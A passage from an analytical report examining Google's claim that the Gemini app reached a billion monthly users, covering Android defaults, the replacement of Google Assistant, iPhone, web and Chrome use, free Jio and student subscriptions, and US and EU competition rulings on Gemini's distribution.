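| AI Mode, from its opening to everyone in the US | May 2025 | May 2026 | 12 months or less |
| Google Photos | May 2015 | July 2019 | 50 months |
| Android | October 2008 | June 2014 | 68 months |
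| Gmail | April 2004 | February 2016 | 142 months |

Bard's opening is the fairest starting point for measuring Gemini's growth, because Google changed the assistant's name and models without closing the service, and Bard users could carry on with Gemini. The iPhone app's release is the weakest starting point, because Gemini already had about 90 million monthly users the month before. Gizmodo's conclusion that Gemini reached a billion users in record time depends on counting from the later dates in its timeline.

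Even counting from Bard's launch, Gemini reached a billion users faster than Photos, Android and Gmail. Gizmodo names Google Maps as an earlier record holder, but Maps had been on the web since 2005, so that record probably makes sense only if the count starts with one of its later phone apps. Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026) lists the 13 products that had over a billion users in May 2026, including Drive, Calendar, Authenticator, Lens and Messages, for which no reliable times are available. Most of these are old enough that they probably took longer than 41 months, but Google has not published the dates needed to confirm this.

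AI Overviews and AI Mode are the main problem for the claim. Pichai said in May 2025 that AI Overviews had over 1.5 billion users, about a year after their launch. AI Mode passed a billion monthly users within a year of opening to everyone in the US, and seven months after Google expanded it around the world. Both reached a billion users faster than the Gemini app did, whichever of the three starting dates is used for the app.

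Thurrott's list suggests that Google counts AI Overviews and AI Mode as parts of Search. They had more than a billion users by the time of the conference, yet neither is among the 13 products listed. This is reasonable for AI Overviews, which appear on a results page whether or not the person wanted one. It is harder to justify for AI Mode, which people generally choose to use. The list also includes Lens, a tool for searching with a camera or a picture, which many people use from within Google Search. Google therefore doesn't treat everything connected to Search as a single product, and the record depends partly on what it counts as a separate one.

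The older products also had fewer people to reach. According to the UN's International Telecommunication Union, about four billion people were online in 2019, when Google Photos reached a billion users, and about six billion in 2025. Gemini reached a billion users in less time than Photos, but that was only about a sixth of everyone online, compared with roughly a quarter for Photos.

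## How Android phones bring people to Gemini

The Gemini app often comes installed on Android phones, while iPhone owners have to download it. Woodward, the head of the app, made this point in an interview cited in EMARKETER's *Gemini’s reach across devices makes AI visibility a multichannel task*. Since September 2026, Gemini has also been the default assistant on most Android phones that can run it, so it opens when the owner holds the power button or says "Hey Google". Android owners can therefore become monthly users without having looked for the app.

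### From a new phone to a monthly user

Suppose Marta buys an Android phone in Spain in October 2026. She set kitchen timers with Google Assistant on her old phone and has never tried Gemini.

The Gemini app is already on Marta's new phone. Bayton, a catalogue of the apps that come with Android devices, lists it on many of the devices in its sample. Marta needs to sign in to her Google account to use the Play Store, and signing in also gives her access to Gemini.

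Gemini is the default assistant on newer Android phones. On older phones, users had to switch to it. Google's *Get started with the Gemini mobile app*, a help page from the app's early days, says that accepting an invitation from Google Assistant or downloading the Gemini app made Gemini the phone's main assistant. Someone who downloaded the app only to make a picture would also have changed which assistant the power button opened. If this was still the rule in the autumn of 2025, people who downloaded the app for Nano Banana, Gemini's image generator, also made Gemini their default assistant.

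A few days later, Marta is cooking and holds down the power button, as she did on her old phone. A small panel opens over the recipe she is reading, and she asks Gemini to set a ten-minute timer, which it does. On some models, people hold the Home button or swipe up from a corner of the screen instead. Marta could also have said "Hey Google" if she had turned that option on. People who already used the phrase with Google Assistant could use it with Gemini as soon as they switched, according to another Google help page.

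Marta is now probably a monthly user. Google hasn't confirmed that setting a timer counts, but the court evidence from 2024 suggests it does. She has never tapped the Gemini icon, and she may think she is still talking to Google Assistant.

She might have started Gemini by accident. According to the same help page, a noise resembling "Hey Google" can activate the assistant. If the owner has left activity storage on, Google keeps a record of the accident and handles it like any other activation. The page covers stored data, not user counts, but a count based on these records would include some accidents unless Google filtered them out.

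### How the path varies

Phone makers differ in whether they install the Gemini app and in which gesture opens the assistant. They make these choices partly under contracts with Google, and an American court restricted the terms of those contracts in 2025. On an employer-owned phone, an administrator may also decide whether Gemini is available.

How Android owners can get Gemini depends on their country. Google's *Gemini モバイルアプリの利用要件*, the Japanese version of its requirements page, has one list of places where people can download the Android app and another of places where they can switch to Gemini through Google Assistant. Mainland China and Russia are on neither list. Ethiopia, Madagascar and Mongolia are only on the second, so the only official way for Android owners there to get Gemini on their phones was to wait for an invitation in Google Assistant.

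The page also marks more than 30 languages, including Greek, Malay and Ukrainian, in which Gemini doesn't respond to "Hey Google". Speakers of these languages have to open it by touch. So do children whose parents supervise their accounts, because Google doesn't offer the phrase on those accounts. Some other functions also have age limits.

Gemini's hardware requirements are low. The app needed Android 12 or later when it came out in February 2024, but 9to5Google (2024) reported in April that Google had lowered the minimum to Android 10. The Japanese page now lists Android 9 and 2 GB of memory, although Google's Android website still lists Android 10. Each reduction let more old and cheap phones run Gemini, so it could replace Google Assistant on more of them.

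Gemini Intelligence, a newer set of AI features for advanced phones, requires at least 12 GB of memory, according to Google. Someone with a cheap phone may therefore have a much more limited assistant than someone with an expensive one, but each counts as one monthly user.

### The replacement of Google Assistant

For more than two and a half years, Android owners could use Gemini as their assistant and switch back if they disliked it. On 14 March 2025, Google announced that it would end that choice by moving more people to Gemini over the following months and making Google Assistant unavailable on most mobile devices later that year. Marquardt (2025), a senior director of product management for the Gemini app, described the plan in *The Assistant experience on mobile is upgrading to Gemini*.

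Google missed its deadline for replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on Android phones. On 20 December 2025, a community manager for the Gemini app wrote that the work would continue into 2026 so that Google could "deliver a seamless transition", according to PPC Land. 9to5Google's *Gemini will replace Google Assistant on Android in 2026* (2025) said it was unclear whether Google had run out of time or wanted to add missing functions first. At that point, people could still switch back to Assistant, even on the Pixel 10, Google's newest phone.

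Google gave users the final date in an email on 4 August 2026. It would start removing access to Google Assistant on 4 September and expected the process to take a few weeks. Schwartz's *Google Assistant to be discontinued on Android starting September 4* quotes the email's warning that people would then be unable to use or return to the old assistant on their phones, tablets or paired devices.

The table sets these dates beside the latest monthly user count that existed at each point.

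| Date | What happened | Latest count for the Gemini app |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2025 | Google announced the replacement | 350 million (March 2025) |
| 20 December 2025 | Google postponed it to 2026 | Over 650 million (October 2025) |
| 4 August 2026 | Google emailed users the removal date | 950 million (July 2026) |
| 11 August 2026 | Google announced a billion users | Over 1 billion |
| 4 September 2026 | Removal began | Over 1 billion (August 2026) |
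| 28 September 2026 | Removal was reaching many phones | Over 1 billion (August 2026) |
| 28 October 2026 | Alphabet published its results | 1 billion or more |

According to reports from late September, many people had lost Google Assistant by then. On 28 September, *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android* (Li, 2026) described the removal as widely rolling out. A day later, in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, Simons (2026) could no longer find the option to switch back on Samsung, POCO and vivo phones. All three phones were running a test version of the Google app, so this alone doesn't show whether ordinary users had also lost the option.

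It is less clear whether Google has finished removing the old assistant from mobile devices. Sharma (2026), in *Users say 'Gemini as the Google Assistant is a disaster'*, wrote on 9 October that Google had removed it from all of them, but the article's summary for search engines limits this to the US and some other regions. The narrower claim fits better with the exemptions.

The removal covered these devices:

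- Android phones and tablets.
- Watches that run Wear OS, Google's system for watches.
- Headphones and earbuds that work with Gemini.
- Cars using Android Auto, which shows the phone's apps on the car's screen.

Cars with Google's software built in kept Google Assistant, as Li noted in *Google Assistant shutting down on Android and Wear OS in September*. The announced shutdown didn't yet apply to televisions, smart speakers or smart displays either, though Google was preparing Gemini for them.

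Some phones were exempt too. In *Gemini to kill off Google Assistant on most Android phones*, Tom's Guide reported in 2025 that phones with less than 2 GB of memory, or running Android 9 or earlier, would keep Google Assistant for the time being. In *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant*, Sharma (2026) expected the same in August for phones below the minimum requirements and for regions where Gemini isn't available.

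### Google's reasons and users' complaints

Google presents the change as an improvement in what an assistant can do. Marquardt compared generative AI with the advances in speech recognition that had made Google Assistant possible in 2016. He argued that generative AI is needed for functions such as Gemini Live and Deep Research, which has Gemini investigate a subject and write a report. He also wrote that Google had added the functions people asked for most, including music, timers and commands from the lock screen. In a later notice, Google promised that Gemini would understand the same commands as Google Assistant and let people speak more naturally.

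In its 2024 planning document, Google had expected the change to bring extra monthly users. Marquardt did not mention this, but the public reasons could still be true, since Google may have wanted both a better assistant and a larger audience.

Complaints were already common before the removal. TechRadar's *'This will be my last Pixel'* collected comments from Reddit on 6 August, two days after the emails. People mainly objected that Gemini was bad at simple tasks, and some wrote that they might stop buying Pixel or Android phones.

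In the October discussion that Sharma describes, one person wanted Gemini to make phone calls, but it often failed to find the contact or called a business with a similar name. Another had mainly used Google Assistant to set timers while cooking, and now asked a partner with an iPhone to set them. A driver said commands in Android Auto froze for a minute or two before the system cancelled them. Others disliked getting long explanations and apologies in reply to a short command.

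In *Pixel Owners Vent Over Forced Switch From Google Assistant to Gemini*, Kellen (2026) reports trouble with music, text messages and routines (sets of smart-home actions started by a single command). Some users blamed the technology itself. A language model can respond differently to the same request, which is useful in conversation but not for turning off the lights. Kellen has never gotten Gemini to navigate to his mother's house by voice, even by spelling her name. He also found satisfied users, including one who makes shopping lists from a photo of a kitchen whiteboard.

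Google's help page from before the removal lists functions that Gemini lacked, including podcasts, news, radio stations, some music services and Interpreter Mode, which translates a conversation aloud. Google advised anyone who needed them to switch back to Google Assistant, which is no longer possible on phones covered by the removal. Google may have added some of these functions to Gemini since then. Simons also notes that Google Assistant could carry out some commands without an internet connection and that the Gemini app has no equivalent.

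The complaints continued into November, when *Google Pixel owners say 'Geminification' has 'ruined' their phones* (Wood, 2026) covered another Reddit discussion. These discussions show that Gemini sometimes fails at tasks the old assistant had reliably done for years, but not how often, because people whose timers work have little reason to post.

These failures may barely affect the monthly count. Someone who asks three times for an alarm before getting one has still used the app, and the extra attempts raise the number of requests. The cook who now relies on an iPhone would drop out of the count only after a month without using Gemini.

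### What the replacement can explain

The forced removal can't explain the billion users that Google announced on 11 August, because it began more than three weeks later. The emails of 4 August may have persuaded some people to switch early, but those people had only a week to do so, and the app already had about 950 million users.

Earlier switches from Google Assistant to Gemini could explain much more of the growth. Marquardt wrote in March 2025 that "millions" of people had already switched and that Google was moving others. Between that month and August 2026, the app gained about 650 million monthly users. Some accepted an invitation to switch, some were switched automatically, and some bought a phone with Gemini already set as the default. Others came for Nano Banana or for reasons unrelated to their phones. Google has not published the size of any of these groups.

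Cars contributed too. According to VietNamNet, Google had recently finished moving Android Auto to Gemini when the August emails went out. A driver who pressed the voice button on the steering wheel to ask for directions would then have reached Gemini instead of Google Assistant, though only drivers who didn't already use Gemini elsewhere would add to the total.

Google has not said what share of the Gemini app's users are on Android. Telecompaper's *Google passes 1 bln monthly users for Gemini app* states that installation on Android devices drove most of the app's adoption, but doesn't make clear whether Google said this or Telecompaper concluded it. The claim is plausible, since Google put iPhone users at only 100 million or more. But the remaining users include people who use the website or a computer, and some Android users may have chosen the app deliberately.

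Having the app installed doesn't in itself make someone a monthly user. AppGoblin's *Google Gemini* puts the app's Android installations at 2.1 billion in the summer of 2026 or later, about twice the number of monthly users Google reported across all devices. Some of those installations were on phones that people have since replaced, and one person can own several devices. Even so, many people probably have the app and don't use it.

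AppGoblin also estimates that only 257 million people use the Android app each month. That is hard to reconcile with Google's figures, because it would mean that some 600 million people use Gemini only on the web or a computer. AppGoblin is a small data site and doesn't explain its estimate. The estimate may be lower because the Google app, a separate program, runs the assistant functions that people open with the power button, so counting how often people open the Gemini app could miss people like Marta.

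Alphabet's October figure, still only "1B+", can't show how many users Gemini gained from the forced removal of Google Assistant. The removal became widespread in the last days of September, so a count for that month would have included little of its effect. Alphabet's next results, probably in February 2027 if it keeps to last year's schedule, could cover full months without Assistant on most phones, but they will show the effect only if Alphabet publishes a more exact number.

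### Whether default users are nominal users

Many people who open Gemini with the power button do so out of habit. They learned the gesture with Google Assistant, and Google later changed it to open Gemini. On this view, the one billion figure partly reflects the number of Android phones in use, and these people are users in name only. If Google assigned the button to a different assistant, they would use that one to set their timers and might not notice the difference.

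The opposing argument is that people who try Gemini once and find it useless soon drop out of the monthly count. A default can lead someone to use Gemini once, but they need a reason to come back. Many installations go unused, which supports this argument because it suggests that having Gemini on the phone is not enough. The iPhone users also support it, since they had to download the app themselves.

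Pichai's statement that daily users tripled in the year to July 2026 also seems to support this argument. Monthly users slightly more than doubled over the same period, so the share of them who used the app on a given day rose by about 40%. If most of the new users had opened Gemini only once, by accident, that share should have fallen.

But a change of default can produce the same pattern. People who used Google Assistant every day to set a timer or an alarm became daily users of Gemini when their phones switched. They raise both the daily and monthly counts, even if they like Gemini no better than Google Assistant. Their daily use shows that they find a voice assistant useful, as they did before Gemini existed. Since September, it has also been weaker evidence that they prefer Gemini, because they can no longer switch back to Google Assistant.

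The word "nominal" describes someone who opens Gemini by accident better than someone who sets a timer with it every day, because the person setting timers gets something from the product. It is unclear whether Gemini gained that person by being better or by taking over the phone's assistant button.

Google could settle much of this with records it probably already has. The simplest would be a breakdown of monthly users by how they start Gemini: the power button, the spoken phrase, the app's icon or the website. Google could also separate people who only make requests that Google Assistant could already handle from people who also use Gemini for something new. If Marta asks in November for a week of meals without nuts, the default has led her to use Gemini for something her old assistant couldn't do well.

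Until September, owners who disliked Gemini could switch back to Google Assistant through the app's menu, and the share who did would be especially informative. If Google moved a million people automatically and only 20,000 switched back, most were content to stay or didn't care enough to change. If 300,000 switched back, the complaints on Reddit would look much more representative.

Because Google is removing Assistant gradually, it could also make the kind of comparison that could have measured Nano Banana's effect. If 1,000 phones lost Google Assistant on 4 September and 1,000 similar phones lost it on 25 September, Google could compare how many people in each group used their assistant between those dates and what they asked for. If equal numbers of people made the same requests, that would mean the switch had mostly moved existing users from one product to the other. If the first group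 used their assistant more, or made new kinds of requests, that would be evidence that they found Gemini itself useful, especially if the change lasted into November. If they used it less, that would suggest the failures were driving people away. The comparison would be fair only if Google chose the order of removal roughly at random, and it has not said how it chose.

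## Browsers, iPhones, work software and free offers

People can also use Gemini through its website, the Chrome browser, Google's office software, an iPhone or a Mac. Of these, Google has published a user count only for the iPhone. The table gives the public evidence on how many people use each route and whether the billion probably includes them. It also covers Siri, Apple's assistant, because Apple now builds it with Google's technology.

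| Route | Published size | Part of the billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini website | Over 2 billion visits in January 2026 (outside estimate) | Almost certainly |
| Gemini in Chrome | None | Probably |
| Gemini panels in Gmail and Docs | None | Probably not |
| iPhone app | 100 million or more active users | Yes |
| Mac app | None | Almost certainly |
| Siri | None | Almost certainly not |

### The website and Chrome

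Anyone with a browser can open gemini.google.com and type a question without installing anything. Fortune (2026) reported that the site passed two billion monthly visits for the first time in January 2026, according to preliminary data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic.

It's hard to estimate the number of users from the number of visits. Two billion visits a month could come from 100 million people who each visit every weekday (about 20 times), or from 500 million who each visit four times. Many of these people probably use the phone app too. If they sign in to the same account on both, their use of the website adds nothing to Google's total.

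Gemini in Chrome is a separate feature of the browser. An "Ask Gemini" button in the top-right corner opens a sidebar next to the page (Gangwar, 2026, *Gemini in Chrome is expanding to even more desktop users*). Someone comparing hotels in three tabs can share all three with Gemini and ask which hotel includes breakfast.

Google has not said whether these people count as users of the Gemini app, but two of its documents suggest that they do. In a notice to administrators of company and school accounts, Google (2025) wrote that their reports would count Gemini in Chrome as Gemini app usage. Google's help page for work and school accounts also groups the website, the phone app and Gemini in Chrome as "Gemini Apps" when it explains usage limits. Neither document is about the monthly count, and a company can group its products differently for different purposes. Still, it would be odd for Google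 to report someone to an employer as a Gemini app user and then leave that person out of the public total.

Google expanded the feature slowly, at first offering it to Workspace customers only if they were adults in the US using it in English on a Mac, a Windows computer or an iPhone. It reached Latin America, the Middle East and Africa in June 2026 (Dent, 2026, *Gemini in Chrome expands further to Latin America and the Middle East*), and desktop computers in Britain in July.

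The Android version can't have contributed much to the billion, because Google began releasing it across the US on 18 August, a week after the announcement (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*). It reached India in October (Cubbins, 2026, *Google expands Gemini in Chrome to Android in India*). If Google does count Gemini in Chrome, later totals will include people who pressed a new button in a browser they already had.

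### Gmail, Docs and other work software

Many office workers have Gemini in a panel beside their emails in Gmail and documents in Docs, and also as a separate app. Google's FAQ for businesses describes the app as a core service in most editions of Workspace, so an employer who pays for Workspace email and calendars usually gets the app too.

The Gemini app and the Gemini panel in Docs can do much the same work, but the one billion monthly users probably include only people who use the app. The count would then leave out an accountant who uses the panel to shorten a paragraph, but include her if she pastes the same paragraph into the Gemini website while signed in to her work account.

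Google has not published a total for either group. It could probably produce one for the app, since it already gives administrators reports on how their own organisations use it. Some employees can't use every route to Gemini. Google said it would block Gemini in Chrome for customers who had signed its agreement under HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, so a nurse whose hospital had signed might have Chrome at work without the Gemini button.

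### What the iPhone figure shows

Google's 100 million or more iPhone users make up about a tenth of Gemini's one billion monthly users if both figures cover a month. If the iPhone figure is a weekly count, the share is larger.

Most of the other 900 million or so users are "probably Android", according to Gizmodo, and that is likely to be right, given how many phones come with Gemini installed. But the 900 million also include people who use Gemini only on the website or a computer. Android's share of the billion would be about 85% if there were 50 million of these people, and about 70% if there were 200 million.

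The groups also overlap. Someone who uses Gemini on an iPhone and through the website on an office PC belongs to both groups, but counts once in the total if they use one account. Complete user counts for each device would therefore add up to more than a billion.

iPhone users are the best evidence that people choose Gemini deliberately. An iPhone comes without the app, and its side button opens Siri. To become a user, someone normally has to find Gemini in the App Store, install it and open it, with a competing assistant already on the phone. The Next Web calls the iPhone figure the strongest number Google released and writes that Google "owns no distribution at all" on iOS.

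That is a slight overstatement. Many iPhone owners have Google's Search app, Chrome, Gmail or YouTube, and Google can promote Gemini in all of them. Gemini in Chrome also works on iPhones. If Google counts people who use it, some of the 100 million may have pressed a button in Chrome without downloading the Gemini app.

The figure also does not measure how often these people return or how many tried Gemini only once. It does not show that Gemini is popular among iPhone owners in general, either. Apple said in January 2021 that more than a billion iPhones were in use, so 100 million users would account for at most a tenth of them.

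The iPhone figure is a poor guide to how many Android users chose Gemini. Some downloaded it as deliberately as any iPhone owner, but Google's figures don't separate them from people whose power button started opening Gemini. The total number of people who chose the app is therefore probably well above 100 million, but there is no good way to estimate how far above.

Google did not say how many Mac users Gemini has. It said that Mac "power users" send prompts about twice as often, but not whether it was comparing them with equally heavy users on other platforms or with all users. If it was comparing them with all users, the result would be unsurprising, because power users are by definition heavy users.

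### Gemini models in Siri

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next AI models on Gemini. Apple presented the result on 8 June. *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (Charlton, 2026) explains that Apple developed the new models with Google, using the technology behind Gemini. The models run on the device or through Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI requests too demanding for a phone.

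Apple used Google's technology to make its own models, and it controls Siri. Headlines about a "Gemini-powered" Siri can give the impression that it passes questions to Google's assistant. But Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told reporters, "The amount of Google Assistant we use is none," according to MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026).

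Apple announced the new assistant, Siri AI, as part of iOS 27. *Gemini-Powered Siri* (Pritchard, 2026), an article last updated in late September, describes it as running on five models built from Gemini. Only some iPhones can use it, and Apple does not offer it in the European Union.

When someone asks Siri AI for a packing list, the phone or Apple's system handles the request without opening the Gemini app. The person doesn't need a Google account, and the conversation doesn't appear among their saved Gemini chats. Google would have no ordinary way to count this person as a monthly user, and nothing in its announcements suggests that it tries.

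The agreement could even reduce the number of people who use the Gemini app on iPhones. Some of them presumably downloaded it because the old Siri could not answer their questions. If the new Siri can, they have less reason to open Gemini, although both use Google's technology.

### Free subscriptions for students and Jio customers

The Gemini app is free to use, but paying subscribers get higher limits and more capable models. Google has given many people these subscriptions for free. The largest known offer was in India, through Reliance Jio, the country's biggest mobile operator.

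Google announced on 30 October 2025 that eligible Jio customers would get its AI Pro plan free for 18 months (Woodward and Ben-Yair, 2025, *Partnering with Reliance to bring the best of Google AI*). The package included higher limits for using the best Gemini model and making images and videos, plus two terabytes of online storage. Google valued it at about ₹35,100, or roughly $400. Customers activated the offer in Jio's app.

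Jio's free Google AI Pro offer was first open to people aged 18 to 25. Jio later dropped the upper age limit and accepted anyone with an unlimited 5G plan costing at least ₹349, as Mathrubhumi reported. The Hindi-language news site Pratahkal (2026) still described the offer as open on 29 October 2026. By 16 November, Jio had closed it to new customers and was offering a subscription to the design program Canva instead, according to *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users* (Chouhan, 2026). People who had already activated AI Pro can keep it for the full 18 months if they stay on a qualifying plan.

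Reuters' *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (2025) puts the number of people who could claim the plan at 500 million. That is close to Jio's entire customer base, which its parent company, Reliance Industries, put at over 524 million in March 2026. Only about 268 million of those customers used 5G, so at most around half could have qualified at that point. There is no public count of how many activated the plan.

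The best evidence of the offer's effect comes from Sensor Tower estimates that Reuters published in mid-December 2025. Gemini's daily users in India had risen by 15% since the offer began in November, to 17 million, an increase of about 2.2 million. In November, around 14% of Gemini's monthly users in India opened the app on a given day. If the same ratio held for the new users, the increase would correspond to roughly 16 million additional monthly users.

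That would be a modest part of the 100 million users that Google added worldwide between its October and February figures. Some of these people would have come without the offer, and Google released Gemini 3 during the same weeks. But the estimate covers only the first month or so, before many older customers had time to sign up.

Someone with a free subscription is not necessarily a monthly user. A Jio customer might activate AI Pro for the storage, back up her photos and WhatsApp messages, and never open Gemini. She should not be counted among the billion monthly users. Using Gemini without a subscription is much more common, since the free version doesn't require one.

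Free premium plans can also increase use without adding users. Anees Hassan, a doctoral student in Hyderabad, told Reuters that he spent three hours a day on the free premium plans for ChatGPT and Gemini, finding citations, improving his writing and making pictures for presentations. He had kept reaching the limits of the ordinary free version.

Google also gains data from free offers. Analysts told Reuters that conversations in India's many languages and dialects help companies fill gaps in their training data. Hassan knew this and had opted out of sharing his data.

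The first Jio subscriptions will expire around the end of April 2027. People who don't want to pay can go back to the free version and remain monthly users, so the number of subscribers could fall sharply with little change in the number of monthly users.

Students have had similar offers. In August 2025, Google offered a free year of AI Pro to university students in the US, Japan, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil. Students at eligible institutions in India could also get the plan free before the Jio deal, according to Republic World's *Reliance Jio Announces Free Google AI Pro Subscription to Users*. A year later, Google offered eligible college students worldwide one free year of a Google AI plan, according to its *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026). Google has not published how many people took up these offers.

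Google also included a year's subscription to AI Pro with its Pixel 10 Pro models. In December 2025, it started selling AI Plus, a cheaper plan, at a heavy discount in India, as it already did in dozens of other countries.

### Where the users are

Google has not broken down Gemini's one billion monthly users by country. Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 118 million monthly users in India in January 2026, as reported in TechCrunch's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users*. Google announced over 750 million monthly users worldwide a few weeks later, which would make India's share about 16%.

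This percentage is rough because it combines an outside estimate with a company's own count. Sensor Tower may miss people who use the website or who open Gemini with an Android phone's power button. If so, India has more than 118 million users, and its share could be higher too.

India was Gemini's largest market by daily users in December 2025. Sensor Tower estimated that the US had 3 million, less than a fifth of the Indian figure. But India has more than four times as many people, so the share of people using Gemini daily was only about a third higher there. iPhones are also much more common in the US, and their owners have to download Gemini themselves.

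There is little evidence about growth outside India and the US beyond Google's internal notes from October 2024, which named Indonesia and the Philippines among the main sources. Google has released no comparable information since, so it is unclear whether these countries still account for much of the growth.

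## Competition rules on how Gemini is distributed

Google can use its contracts with phone makers to influence which apps they preinstall. It also controls Android, so it decides what a rival assistant can do once installed. A US court restricted the contracts in 2025. In July 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Markets Act, ordered Google to open 11 Android functions to other companies' AI services. Google is challenging both decisions in court.

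### How a search case came to cover Gemini

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search, mainly through contracts. Some bundled Search and Chrome with apps that phone makers wanted, such as YouTube and Maps. Others gave phone makers and mobile operators a share of Google's revenue, on terms that kept rival search engines out. Separate deals made Google the default search engine in Apple's and Mozilla's browsers. These contracts brought Google far more searches than any rival, and Google used the data from those searches to improve its results, which attracted more people.

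AI assistants had little to do with that ruling, but by the time Mehta heard evidence on remedies in 2025, people were asking chatbots many of the questions they used to type into a search engine. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which Mehta wrote in December to explain his final judgment, describes chatbots as a new threat to search engines. He worried that Google would respond by using the same kinds of contracts to secure the market for assistants.

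Google objected that AI had played no part in the violation. Mehta answered that a court can forbid the same type of conduct even when it involves a newer product. He relied partly on the Microsoft case of the early 2000s, whose remedy also covered newer technologies that could do a similar job to the software at issue.

The judgment covers AI products, including the Gemini app, if one of their main functions is answering questions on a wide range of subjects. Mehta chose this definition over a broader one that would have included AI features in Photos, Gmail and Drive, so the judgment covers roughly the same Google products that the company probably includes in its monthly user count.

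### What Google's contracts may say

Mehta announced the remedies on 2 September 2025 and entered the final judgment on 5 December. Picker (2025), in *Antitrust*, a collection of course materials, reproduces part of the September decision's list of forbidden contract terms. Under these rules, Google may not:

- Refuse a phone maker the Play Store, or any other Google app, unless it also installs Gemini.
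- Make its payments for placing one app, such as Search, depend on the phone maker also placing Gemini.
- Make its payments depend on a partner keeping Gemini in place for more than a year.
- Stop a partner from offering a rival AI assistant, search engine or browser alongside Google's.

Google can still pay companies to install Gemini and feature it prominently, as long as the deal isn't exclusive, according to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*. Judge Mehta did not ban the payments entirely because he expected a ban to harm other companies. He also refused to make Google sell Chrome or to require a screen where people choose between services.

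Google then wanted the judgment worded to forbid only agreements that contain a banned condition. The government pointed out that Google could get the same result without an agreement, by refusing to license the Play Store to a phone maker that had turned down its other apps. Mehta sided with the government, and under the judgment Google "shall not condition" one product on another.

They also disagreed about the length of contracts. Google proposed multiyear deals that partners could leave once a year. Mehta required every deal to end after one year, because Google's partners had tended to renew without seriously considering anyone else. With a fixed end date, rivals also know when to make an offer. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) confirms that the limit applies to deals for the default AI app as well as for search.

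A phone maker can make Gemini the default assistant on its expensive phones and accept a better offer from OpenAI for its cheap ones. Google can't withhold the Play Store in response, or make its payments for the expensive phones depend on Gemini being the default on the cheap ones too. Likewise, Google couldn't pay Apple for a place in Siri on condition that Apple also gave Gemini one in Safari.

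The judgment deals with what Google demands from other companies. Mehta rejected a proposed ban on Google favouring its own products, and none of the four rules appears to stop Google from replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on phones that people already own.

### The payments to Samsung

The best-known Gemini contract is with Samsung. Peter Fitzgerald, a Google vice president who worked with device makers, testified in April 2025 that Google had started paying Samsung in January to install Gemini on its phones. The contract was to last at least two years and gave Samsung a fixed monthly payment for each device with Gemini installed, plus a share of the app's revenue.

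The amount Google pays Samsung to distribute Gemini is not public. A Justice Department lawyer called it "enormous", and Economic Liberties' *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* repeats the word. Economic Liberties campaigns against monopolies and wants a complete ban on such payments. It puts Google's separate payments to Apple for search at an estimated $20 billion a year, but that figure doesn't indicate how much Samsung receives, because search advertising earns far more than Gemini.

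It is impossible to work out what Google pays for each additional Gemini user without knowing the size of its payments. A payment for each device also covers people who would have downloaded the app anyway and people who never open it. If Google paid for 100 phones and 40 of their owners used Gemini, but 25 of those 40 would have installed it themselves, the contract would have brought in 15 users.

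The contract shows that Google thought the position was worth paying for. District Court judge Mehta, however, mentioned it because he saw it as evidence that his 2024 ruling was already changing how Google dealt with its partners. A new contract with a two-year minimum would break the one-year limit, but Google could still offer Samsung a monthly payment and a share of revenue for a single year.

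### Bundling Gemini with Maps and YouTube

Google's draft of the final judgment treated Gemini more leniently than Search. It would have stopped Google from using any of its apps as leverage to get Search or Chrome onto a phone, but for Gemini it ruled out only Search, Chrome and the Play Store as leverage. Mehta called the difference a "semantic head fake" and said it would let Google license Maps to a phone maker only if the phone maker also distributed Gemini.

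At a hearing on 8 October 2025, Google's lawyers argued that the company should be able to offer Maps and YouTube only to phone makers that distributed Gemini exclusively. They said that none of these apps was a monopoly product, that the market for AI assistants was new and competitive, and that Microsoft distributed its assistant, Copilot, in the same way.

Mehta found no evidence that Microsoft did so. Even if it did, he wrote, the purpose of the remedy was to let others compete with Google, not to keep Google level with its competitors. He applied the same protection against bundling to Gemini as to Search.

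The exception could have made the Play Store rule much less useful by letting Google apply similar pressure with YouTube and Maps. Many buyers expect an Android phone to have both apps, so a company that refused Gemini would have risked selling a less attractive phone.

Google also told the court that it lacked market power in AI assistants. Three weeks later, Pichai announced that the Gemini app had over 650 million monthly users. Both statements can be true, because a product can have many users who could easily leave. But Google will find it harder to present Gemini as a newcomer as the app grows.

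### Where the American appeals stand

Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026. The Justice Department and a group of states filed theirs on 3 February, the day the remedies took effect, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) and Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026).

Google wants the appeals court to overturn the finding that it broke the law. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports Google's argument that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" its search engine because it was the best for their users and earned them the most money. If the court overturns the finding, the restrictions on Gemini contracts would also lose their legal basis.

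The government wants the court to uphold the finding and reconsider the payments. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' warning that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of its past conduct. The states' request concerns default search engines, so granting it wouldn't automatically end the payments to Samsung for Gemini.

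When the Justice Department filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on 21 October, the court had not yet scheduled oral argument. The department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Even with a hearing that early, a decision would probably not come before 2027.

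### The EU's decision on Android

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, Google must let other companies' services work, free of charge, with the Android functions that its own services use. The European Commission opened proceedings on 27 January 2026 to specify what this means for AI assistants, published draft measures in April, and adopted the final decision on 16 July.

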